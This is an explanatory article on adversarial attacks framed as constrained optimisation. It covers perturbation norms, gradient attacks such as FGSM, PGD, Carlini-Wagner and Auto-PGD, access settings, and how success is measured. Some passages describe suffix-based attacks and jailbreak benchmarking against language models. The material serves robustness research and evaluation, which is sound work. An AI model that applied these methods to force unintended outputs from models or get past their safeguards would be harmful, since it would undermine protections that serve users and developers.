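# Adversarial attacks as constrained optimisation: how input type, access to the model and the measure of perturbation size change them

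## What problem does an adversarial attack solve?

An adversarial attack is a search for a change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong output, or a particular output that the attacker wants. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. An altered input that works is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation. In the standard illustration, the attacker adds faint noise to a photograph, and an image classifier labels it as a different object, though a person still sees the same one. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists similar attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and chatbots.

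Researchers usually write the search as a constrained optimisation problem, in which they maximise or minimise a quantity, normally some measure of the model's error, while limiting how much of the input may change. Real attackers often use simpler methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages for which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 doubtful samples. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. Optimisation is still useful for finding out how weak a model is, because researchers use it to look for the worst input within a stated limit rather than any input that causes an error.

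### One image classifier and one language model

An image classifier takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) as input. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector with 784 entries, one brightness per pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, because each pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value. Each value usually ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The classifier uses the vector to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

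The loss is a single number that measures how bad the classifier's answer is. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a vector with one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights (the numbers a model learns) to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

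A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents a text as a sequence of whole numbers between 1 and $V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The model replaces each number with a learned vector, called an embedding, and the rest of the computation resembles the classifier's. It produces $V$ logits, which are converted into a probability for each possible next token.

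Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer with the harmless falsehood "bananas are blue", which we assume is three tokens long. The probability of the string is the product of the three next-token probabilities, each computed given the earlier target tokens. If these are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.01 and the loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6. Here the attacker wants to lower the loss, because it measures the distance from the attacker's target rather than from the truth.

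### Two statements of the problem

Say the attacker decides beforehand how large the perturbation may be. That limit is the budget, $\varepsilon$, and a fixed-budget attack does as much damage as it can within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

In this formula $x$ is the original input with $d$ entries, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation, $L$ the loss and $\|\delta\|_p$ the size of the perturbation under some norm. The last condition keeps pixel values within the range an image file can store.

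A minimum-norm attack swaps the goal and the limit. It looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model's answer, $C(x+\delta)$, wrong:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

By 2004, researchers had published work on how spammers evaded simple linear filters. According to NIST, two groups independently discovered in 2013 that they could use gradients to build adversarial examples for neural networks as well as linear models.

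The fixed-budget version comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013. Its main case was a malicious PDF file and a detector that counts keywords in it. The attacker tries to make the detector's "malicious" score as low as possible by adding keywords, up to a set number. She may not remove any, since that could break the file. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough to evade it. Biggio and colleagues explained that an attacker would keep lowering the score even after the file could get through, because the defender can catch a borderline file by moving the threshold slightly.

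In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed the minimum-norm version of the problem for image networks. The requirement that the answer must change is hard for gradient methods to handle, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Szegedy's group instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared length and the loss towards a chosen wrong class, and searched for the weight that gave the closest adversarial example.

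A solver for the first problem can also be used for the second. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the attacker can use binary search to narrow down the smallest budget that works. Suppose a fixed-budget attack on an image succeeds at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, which is 16 steps on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files. The attacker then tries 8/255 and succeeds, tries 4/255 and fails, succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255. After these four further attacks, the attacker knows that the smallest budget at which this attack works lies between 5/255 and 6/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses this search to put both kinds of attack on one scale. Converting in the other direction takes less computation. Given the minimum perturbation for each image in a test set, the fraction that fall below $\varepsilon$ is the success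 rate at that budget, for any choice of $\varepsilon$.

Solving either problem exactly for a neural network is usually infeasible, so practical methods approximate the answer, using anything from a single gradient step to hundreds of small ones. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example of that size exists. If the attack fails, there may still be one that a better solver would have found. The 5/255 in the example above could be such a case.

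### Measuring the perturbation

The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

In a small example, an attack adds the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0.12) to an image of four pixels with brightness (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80). The squares of the perturbation's entries, 0.0009, 0.0016, 0 and 0.0144, add up to 0.0169, so its L2 norm is 0.13. Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, which is 0.12 at the last one. With a budget of 0.125, the perturbation is allowed under L-infinity but not under L2. Pixel values also cannot exceed 1, so if the last pixel had started at 0.95, it could have risen by only 0.05.

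Biggio's group instead measured perturbation size by adding up the absolute changes, which for the PDF files meant counting the added keywords. Some attacks on images limit how many pixels may change. A budget can be interpreted only if its scale is known, since 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Norms are a poor measure of how much a text has changed. If each token is written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, any two different tokens are exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart in L2 and 1 apart in L-infinity, whether the attacker has swapped in a synonym or gibberish. Text attacks therefore tend to limit something countable. *Claudini* (2026), a study of white-box attacks on language models, uses a version of the fixed-budget problem in which a token count replaces the norm. It fixes the amount of computation and the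 number of tokens in a suffix that the attacker adds to the prompt, then minimises the loss on a target string within those limits.

### Input, access and norm

The norm is one of three choices that shape an attack, and it matters mainly for images. The type of input is another. Pixel values are close enough to continuous that an attacker can change all of them slightly in the direction of the gradient. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't move "cat" a small step towards "dog". The attacker can still use the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector or the embedding to find promising swaps, but has to try actual tokens to see whether they work.

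The remaining choice is access, meaning what the attacker knows about the victim model, the one to fool.

| Access | What the attacker has to work with |
| --- | --- |
| White-box | The weights, and so exact gradients |
| Black-box, score-based | Output scores, such as probabilities, for each input sent to the model |
| Black-box, decision-based | Only the final answer for each input sent |
| Black-box, transfer | No answers from the victim; a surrogate model that the attacker holds in full and attacks in its place |

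Definitions of these settings vary. NIST assumes that a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and calls an attack grey-box when the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a network's architecture but not its weights. An attack can also combine settings. Biggio's group trained surrogates on only 100 PDF files, labelled them with the victim detector's outputs, and evaded the victim only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

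### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one, such as labelling a cat as a toaster or, for a language model, producing "bananas are blue". Any perturbation that reaches a given wrong class also meets the untargeted goal, so with a perfect solver an untargeted attack never needs a larger perturbation than a targeted one. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest wrong class.

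The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, but papers calculate it differently. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 800, the success rate is 75%. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide all wrong answers by all adversarial examples. If the 200 images that were originally misclassified stay wrong, the same attack scores 80%. The two formulas agree when the classifier gets every original image right.

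With language models, someone must also decide whether a free-form answer counts as a success. A computer can check for an exact string. But when the goal is a "jailbreak", getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored eight attacks on three models. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when another language model rated whether the response was a specific and convincing answer. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses merely restated the request.

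### Why a bare success rate means little

How dangerous an attack is depends on its success within a budget and on three other outcomes. The first is transferability, which is how often adversarial examples built on a surrogate model also fool a victim model. The second is the amount of resources the search uses, and the third is perceptibility, or whether people notice the change. The norm is at best a stand-in for perceptibility, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance measure perfectly captures human judgements of similarity.

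The basic units for measuring an attack's computation are the forward pass, which computes an output from an input, and the backward pass, which computes a gradient. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations on images, caps the total number of passes because the number of iterations is misleading. Some attacks use two passes per iteration, and others restart several times or tune their own settings along the way. Attacks on language models may also call a second model to propose prompts and a third to judge the replies. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) converts all of this computation into FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, which does not depend on the hardware.

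A success rate is hard to interpret if any of these conditions is left out. Differences in access alone can change it from nearly 100% to below 10%. Wang and colleagues ran a ten-step gradient attack on 1,000 images with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The attack fooled ResNet-50, whose gradients it used, on 99.6% of the images. The same adversarial examples fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a different design, 7.5% of the time.

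The number of attempts has a similar effect. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-0.99^K$, which is about 60% for 90 tries, even though the attack itself is no better. Real attempts are seldom independent, but the effect shows up in experiments too. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after they evened out the number of responses each could use. They also had to change the structure of the first attack's search, so the response limit may not explain the whole swing.

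*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if the judge measures success properly in both cases. It gives a medical analogy in which nobody would compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. The paper is about language models, but the same problem arises in image research. Dong and colleagues found that changing the budget or the number of attack steps could change which of two defended classifiers held up better against an attack. They therefore plot success against the budget and against the number of steps or queries, instead of ranking defences on a single number.

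## What changes when size is measured by L2 instead of L-infinity?

Under L-infinity, an attacker can change each pixel value up to a fixed limit, regardless of the changes to the others. L2 instead limits the combined size of all the changes, so a large change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the rest.

### The best single step under each norm

When the perturbation is small, the loss changes almost linearly:

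$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+g_1\delta_1+\dots+g_d\delta_d$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If we treat the approximation as exact and ignore the limits on pixel values, we can derive a formula for the best perturbation.

Under L-infinity, the attacker can maximise each term by itself, because $\delta_i$ may take any value from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ whatever the other entries are. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where the gradient is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. Each term then adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$, so the total gain is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of $g$, which is the sum of its absolute entries. Under L2, it helps to write the sum as $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. This is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient and uses the whole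 budget. The two answers are:

$$\delta_\infty=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\quad\text{gain }\varepsilon\|g\|_1\qquad\qquad \delta_2=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\quad\text{gain }\varepsilon\|g\|_2$$

If the gradient of the loss is $g=(3,-4,0)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the L-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1, 0), which raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The gradient has length 5, so the L2 step is (0.06, −0.08, 0), which raises the loss by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5.

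The sign step gains more here only because it is longer, with an L2 length of about 0.141. An L2 step of that length would be (0.085, −0.113, 0) and would gain 0.707, slightly more than the sign step, but its second entry would exceed the L-infinity limit. So each step is best only under its own norm. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) compares seven complete attacks and reports the same pattern, with repeated sign steps strongest under L-infinity and repeated L2 steps strongest under L2.

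The L-infinity step is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs only one gradient. With a budget of 0.25, it made a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. For logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier, the step is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget. One such classifier misclassified 1.6% of 3s and 7s before the attack and 99% after it.

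Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to the number of pixels. If a linear model has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the sign step moves its score by $\varepsilon mn$, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Under an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the best step moves the score by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$ if the weights are equal in size. Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore quadruples the change in score under L-infinity but only doubles it under L2.

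Under L1, the best step uses the whole budget on the entry with the largest gradient, which in the example gives (0, −0.1, 0) and a gain of 0.4. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) gives a formula for the best step under every norm between L2 and L-infinity. For the L4 norm, which uses fourth powers where L2 uses squares, the formula gives (0.080, −0.088, 0) and a gain of 0.59. The changes become more equal in size as the norm gets closer to L-infinity.

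### What each budget permits

The two norms limit each other. For any perturbation with $d$ entries,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A perturbation's L2 norm equals its L-infinity norm when only one entry changes. For a given L-infinity norm, the L2 norm is largest when all entries change by the same amount, up or down. A sign step almost always does this, so its L2 norm is about as large as its L-infinity budget allows.

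CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, so an image has 3,072 values and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. If the attacker spreads the L2 budget of 0.5 evenly, each value can change by about 2.3/255. If the attacker changes only one value, it can change by half the full range, about 16 times what the L-infinity budget permits.

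The table repeats the conversion for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels. It uses the budgets that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) treat as standard in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

| | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Greatest L2 length it allows | 1.74 | 6.09 |
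| Usual L2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Change per value if spread evenly | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| Values it can change by the full L-infinity budget | 254 (8%) | 36,577 (24%) |
| Most concentrated use | One value by half the range | Nine values by the full range |

In both columns, each budget permits perturbations that the other forbids. An L2 budget is also hard to interpret without the image size. Kotyan and Vargas (2019) raise this problem for both L1 and L2 in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*. On an ImageNet picture, an L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly would change each pixel value by a third of 1/255, which is less than an ordinary image file can record.

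### Why the sign step works

The sign step changes a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 by as much as one with a gradient of 4. This makes sense under L-infinity, which limits each pixel's change separately, so changing the weak pixel is worthwhile even for a tiny gain. Under L2 it would be wasteful, because changing the weak pixel would leave less of the shared budget for the strong one.

Even so, some researchers have seen the loss of the gradient's magnitudes as a flaw. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) argues that the sign step is suboptimal because it points in a different direction from the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is $\|g\|_1/(\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2)$ if no entry of the gradient is zero. For a gradient whose entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the angle is about 37 degrees. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) accepts that the sign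 step uses the full budget, but objects that it allows few directions, only eight for an input with two entries.

These objections fail for one step on a linear loss. The gradient is the steepest direction only if we measure distance by L2, and *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that the sign of the gradient gives the steepest direction under L-infinity. The objections are stronger when an attack takes several steps, because the loss is curved and the best final perturbation may change some pixels by less than the limit.

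*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares three versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The standard version takes several small steps using the sign of the gradient, and after each step it clips every entry of the perturbation to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The "raw" version uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. The "unclipped" version also uses the raw gradient, but it keeps a running total of the steps that may go outside that range. It clips only a copy of the total, which it adds to the image whenever it needs a new gradient and once more at the end.

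The group tuned the step sizes and ran seven steps in 19 combinations of network, dataset and budget. All the networks had been trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust, which is called adversarial training. Removing the sign alone weakened the attack in 15 of the 19 cases, by up to 4.9 percentage points. The unclipped version matched or beat the signed one in all 19, but never by more than 1.2 points.

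The results on one CIFAR-10 network suggest why the raw version does badly. After seven steps, the signed attack had moved 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of the budget, compared with 59.1% for the raw attack. Many pixels with small gradients had barely changed under the raw attack. For pixels with large gradients, clipping kept removing the information about magnitude that the raw gradient was meant to add. The unclipped attack was the strongest of the three with only 70.6% of values at the edge, so an attack's strength doesn't depend only on how much of the budget it fills.

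Taking the gradient's sign is therefore convenient but not necessary. It also makes the step size easier to choose. Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from a fifth to twice the budget for signed steps, but had to try multipliers from 1 to beyond 30,000 for raw gradients, whose entries are tiny. The difference almost disappears with more steps. When they replaced the first two steps of a stronger 100-step signed attack with unclipped ones, the networks' accuracy fell by at most a third of a percentage point.

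### Does robustness under one norm carry over to the other?

There is a mathematical reason to expect some robustness to carry over between the two norms. Finlay and colleagues showed that training on one-step adversarial examples is nearly the same as adding a penalty on the size of the loss's input gradient to the ordinary training loss. Training under L-infinity penalises the gradient's L1 norm, and training under L2 penalises its L2 norm. Since a vector's L2 norm is never larger than its L1 norm, reducing the L1 norm also limits the L2 norm. The guarantee is much weaker in the other direction, because the L1 norm can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times the L2 norm, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

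There are also proofs that, on some tasks, no single classifier is best under both L2 and L-infinity. The main theorem on norms in Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) is about L-infinity and L1, although people often cite the paper for L2 and L-infinity. It uses a task with one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label of +1 or −1, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards the label. An L-infinity attacker can reverse all the weak features by changing each a little, and an L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature by using the whole budget on it. At the budgets in the theorem, every classifier averages at least 50% error across the two attacks, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

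*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves that the safest boundary between two classes can differ under L2 and L-infinity. In its example, the classes lie on two concentric spheres. The safest boundary under L2 is a third sphere halfway between them. The safest boundary under L-infinity comes very close to the inner sphere in places, and closer still as the number of dimensions grows. With radii of 1 and 3 and 3,072 dimensions, the halfway sphere is at an L2 distance of 1 from both classes. The paper's formula puts the L-infinity boundary about 0.05 from the inner sphere at its nearest known point, so an L2 attacker there needs a perturbation only about a twentieth as long as the halfway sphere would require. The proof compares ideal boundaries, but real networks fall well short of the ideal under either norm, so training under one norm may still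 help against the other.

On MNIST, adversarial training under one norm hardly helped against attacks under the other. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3, then attacked it under L2 with a budget of 2. It classified 11.3% of the images correctly, compared with 8.5% for a network without adversarial training. A network trained against L2 attacks classified 0.4% correctly under the L-infinity attack.

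The L-infinity network at first looked robust to L2 attacks, because attacks that follow the gradient mostly failed. Its first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below a threshold, and most MNIST pixels are black. An L2 attacker can raise a few of these pixels above the threshold, but the gradient there is zero, so it doesn't show that doing so would work. Attacks that didn't use gradients broke the network. This effect, called gradient masking, can make robustness seem to carry over from one norm to another better than it does.

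The carry-over is substantial on colour photographs. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended networks on 1,000 images each, using a combination of attacks limited to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. The tested networks include two pairs for CIFAR-10. The two networks in each pair have the same developers but were trained with different norms. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

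| Developers and training norm | L2 attack, budget 0.5 | L-infinity attack, budget 8/255 | L1 attack, budget 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rade, L-infinity | 65.3 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| Rade, L2 | 77.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Engstrom, L-infinity | 58.6 | 51.5 | 4.7 |
| Engstrom, L2 | 70.4 | 30.1 | 27.1 |

Under the L2 attack, networks trained for L2 were about 12 percentage points more accurate than those trained for L-infinity. Under the L-infinity attack, networks trained for L-infinity were more accurate by 13 points in one pair and 21 in the other. But networks trained for the norm not used in the attack still got 30% to 65% of images right, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training got none right at half the L-infinity budget.

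Training under L-infinity gave little protection against L1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) also found that networks trained this way were weakest against L1 attacks. Across ten networks from a public leaderboard, accuracy under the worst norm averaged 23.5 points lower than under L-infinity alone.

Developers can train a network against several norms at once, but improving robustness under one norm can reduce it under another. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against L-infinity attacks and another against L1 attacks, which classified 71.0% and 66.2% of attacked images correctly under their respective norms. A single network trained for both got 61.1% right when the attacker could choose the norm for each image, about 5 points below the 66.2% that would have been possible without a trade-off. In the 2026 comparison, a network trained under L1, L2 and L-infinity together ranked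 third of 20 under L1, seventh under L2 and fifteenth under L-infinity.

The norm may also affect whether one-step adversarial training works. Mehouachi and Jabari trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step adversarial examples. Under L-infinity with a budget of 8/255, the networks' accuracy against a 50-step attack suddenly collapsed during training. Under L2 with a budget of 32/255, it stayed stable. They attribute the collapse to the sign step used under L-infinity, which changes every pixel even when the gradient is concentrated in a few. But the sign steps were also up to 14 times as long as the L2 steps, which had an L2 length of 0.125, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of step length.

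### Why success rates under the two norms are not comparable

Every network in the table of CIFAR-10 results was more accurate under the L2 attack than under the L-infinity attack, including those trained for L-infinity. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues tested ten networks, all trained under L-infinity, and all were less accurate under L2. One of them classified 33.1% of images correctly under L-infinity and 3.4% under L2. But the usual L2 budget is relatively larger on ImageNet, where it is 49% of the greatest length that the L-infinity budget allows, compared with 29% on CIFAR-10. The reversal therefore does not mean that L2 attacks are weak on small images and strong on large ones.

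No fixed exchange rate would solve this problem. In the linear approximation, the two attackers gain equally when

$$\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_\infty}=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

The right-hand side depends on the network and the image. It ranges from 1, if only one pixel value has a nonzero gradient, to $\sqrt{d}$, if all gradients are equally large. Mehouachi and Jabari interpret its square as the number of values that effectively matter. For $g=(3,-4,0)$, the square is 49/25, or about 2. At the usual budgets, the L-infinity attacker gains more if the square is above a threshold of 254 on CIFAR-10 or 36,577 on ImageNet, and the L2 attacker gains more if it is below the threshold.

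Published comparisons can mislead readers who overlook the budgets. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) describes L2 attacks as hard to see but not very effective. Its ImageNet tests used an L2 budget of 0.25, or 0.16/255 per value when spread evenly. Under that attack, a network from Engstrom's group classified 65.0% of images correctly, down from 70.0% without an attack. The network that fell to 3.4% in the 2026 tests came from the same group, but the L2 budget in those tests was twelve times as large.

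*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) interprets a similar result more carefully. Its defence held up better under L2 at 64/255 than under L-infinity at 8/255, and the paper attributes this to a weaker attack rather than to greater robustness under L2. The attack is weaker because 64/255 is a small L2 budget, far less than the L2 length of a sign step at 8/255 on an image of any realistic size. The paper instead explains the weakness by saying that L2 spreads the change over all pixels, which L2 doesn't require.

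Some researchers choose L-infinity and L2 budgets that are closer in length. *S2O* (2026), a study of adversarial training, pairs 2/255 with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 8/255 with 1.5, both near the even-spread conversion for CIFAR-10. This removes the largest mismatch, but perturbations of equal length may still differ in how visible they are to people and how well the resulting adversarial examples transfer.

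It is safer to compare networks under one norm at a time and, as Dong and colleagues do, over a range of budgets. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained only under L-infinity beat the one trained under all three norms by 70.3% to 58.9%. But Scionis and colleagues found that the order reversed at larger L2 budgets.

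## Which methods work best on images with full access to the model?

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can compute the exact gradient of the loss at any image. It is harder to raise the loss while keeping the perturbation small. In a 2024 comparison of 102 attack implementations, a self-adjusting form of projected gradient descent called Auto-PGD did best under L-infinity. Under L2, Auto-PGD tied with a faster attack called DDN. In 2026, researchers got slightly better results under L2 by combining several attacks. All of these methods repeat a gradient step many times and differ mainly in how they handle the constraint.

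### Penalties with a searched weight

Szegedy's group, as explained earlier, turned the minimum-norm problem into a weighted sum, in which the loss acts as a penalty for failing to fool the network. If $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants and $x'$ is the altered image, the problem becomes:

$$\min_{x'}\ c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2+L(x',t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\in[0,1]^d$$

They solved it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and can keep each variable within set limits. Each run solves the problem for one value of the weight $c$. The perturbation is too small to fool the network if $c$ is too large, and larger than necessary if $c$ is too small, so the attacker has to repeat the whole optimisation with different weights.

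Carlini and Wagner kept the search over weights but changed the variables and the loss. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, their attack adjusts a vector $w$ and computes the image as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$. The tanh function only takes values between −1 and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid pixel: 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.02. An ordinary optimiser can then search freely. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) writes the full problem as:

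$$\min_{w}\ \left\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\right\|_2^2+c\,f\!\left(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

The untargeted version of $f$ compares the logit $Z_y$ of the correct class with the highest of the others:

$$f(x')=\max\left(Z_y(x')-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i(x'),\,-\kappa\right)$$

With $\kappa=0$, this term stops changing once the network misclassifies the image, and the optimiser then only shrinks the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident mistake. The weight $c$ now multiplies the loss rather than the distance, so the attack fails if $c$ is too small.

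A simplified case shows why the right weight $c$ is hard to guess. Suppose the correct class leads by $m$, and moving a distance $r$ in the best direction reduces the lead to $m-sr$. The attacker minimises $r^2+c\max(m-sr,0)$, and the solution reaches the boundary between the classes only if $c$ is at least $2m/s^2$. For $m=1$ and $s=5$, the minimum weight is 0.08. If the logits respond half as strongly to the perturbation, so that $s=2.5$, it quadruples to 0.32.

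Real networks vary far more than this. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best weight for MNIST images ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of 65,536. Networks with adversarial training often needed higher weights, as the formula would predict if training makes their logits less sensitive to the input. With its usual settings, Carlini and Wagner's attack tries nine weights, with up to 10,000 iterations for each. On 1,000 ImageNet images, this took an average of 21,309 gradient computations per image and more than 35 hours in total on one graphics card.

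### Projection after each step

Fixed-budget attacks have an easier constraint, because the size limit depends only on the perturbation and not on the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can therefore move the perturbation back to the nearest point within the budget after each step:

$$\delta\leftarrow P_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,u\big),\qquad u=\mathrm{sign}(g)\ \text{for L-infinity},\quad u=\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\ \text{for L2}$$

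Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $u$ is the best single-step direction under each norm, as derived in the previous section. Under L-infinity, the projection $P_\varepsilon$ clips each entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Under L2, it multiplies $\delta$ by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ if its length exceeds $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Finally, the attacker clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

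In a simple example, an image has two pixels with brightness (0.50, 0.30), and a perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ changes the loss by $4\delta_1+3\delta_2-25\delta_2^2$. The gradient is $(4,\ 3-50\delta_2)$. Brightening the first pixel always raises the loss, but brightening the second raises it only until $\delta_2$ reaches 0.06. The table shows two steps of size 0.08 with a budget of 0.1.

| | L-infinity | L2 |
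| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at the original image | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Perturbation after step 1 | (0.08, 0.08) | (0.064, 0.048) |
| Size, so no projection needed | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gain in loss | 0.40 | 0.342 |
| New gradient | (4, −1) | (4, 0.6) |
| After step 2, before projection | (0.16, 0) | (0.143, 0.060) |
| After projection | (0.10, 0) | (0.092, 0.039) |
| Gain in loss | 0.40 | 0.448 |

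At the second step, the L-infinity projection reduces only the first entry, whereas the L2 projection shrinks both by the same factor. The L2 attack is already close to its best possible gain of about 0.449. The L-infinity attack has overshot the best value for the second pixel. If it continues with the same step size, that pixel will alternate between 0 and 0.08, and the gain between 0.40 and 0.48, so the attack will never reach the gain of 0.49 at (0.10, 0.06).

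In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size as a main weakness of PGD. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and such small steps didn't give better results. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 iterations come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

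At each check, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best image it has found so far. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, a form of momentum. In the two-pixel example, halving the step twice, to 0.02, would be enough to get from (0.10, 0.08) to the best perturbation. The user has to choose only the number of iterations.

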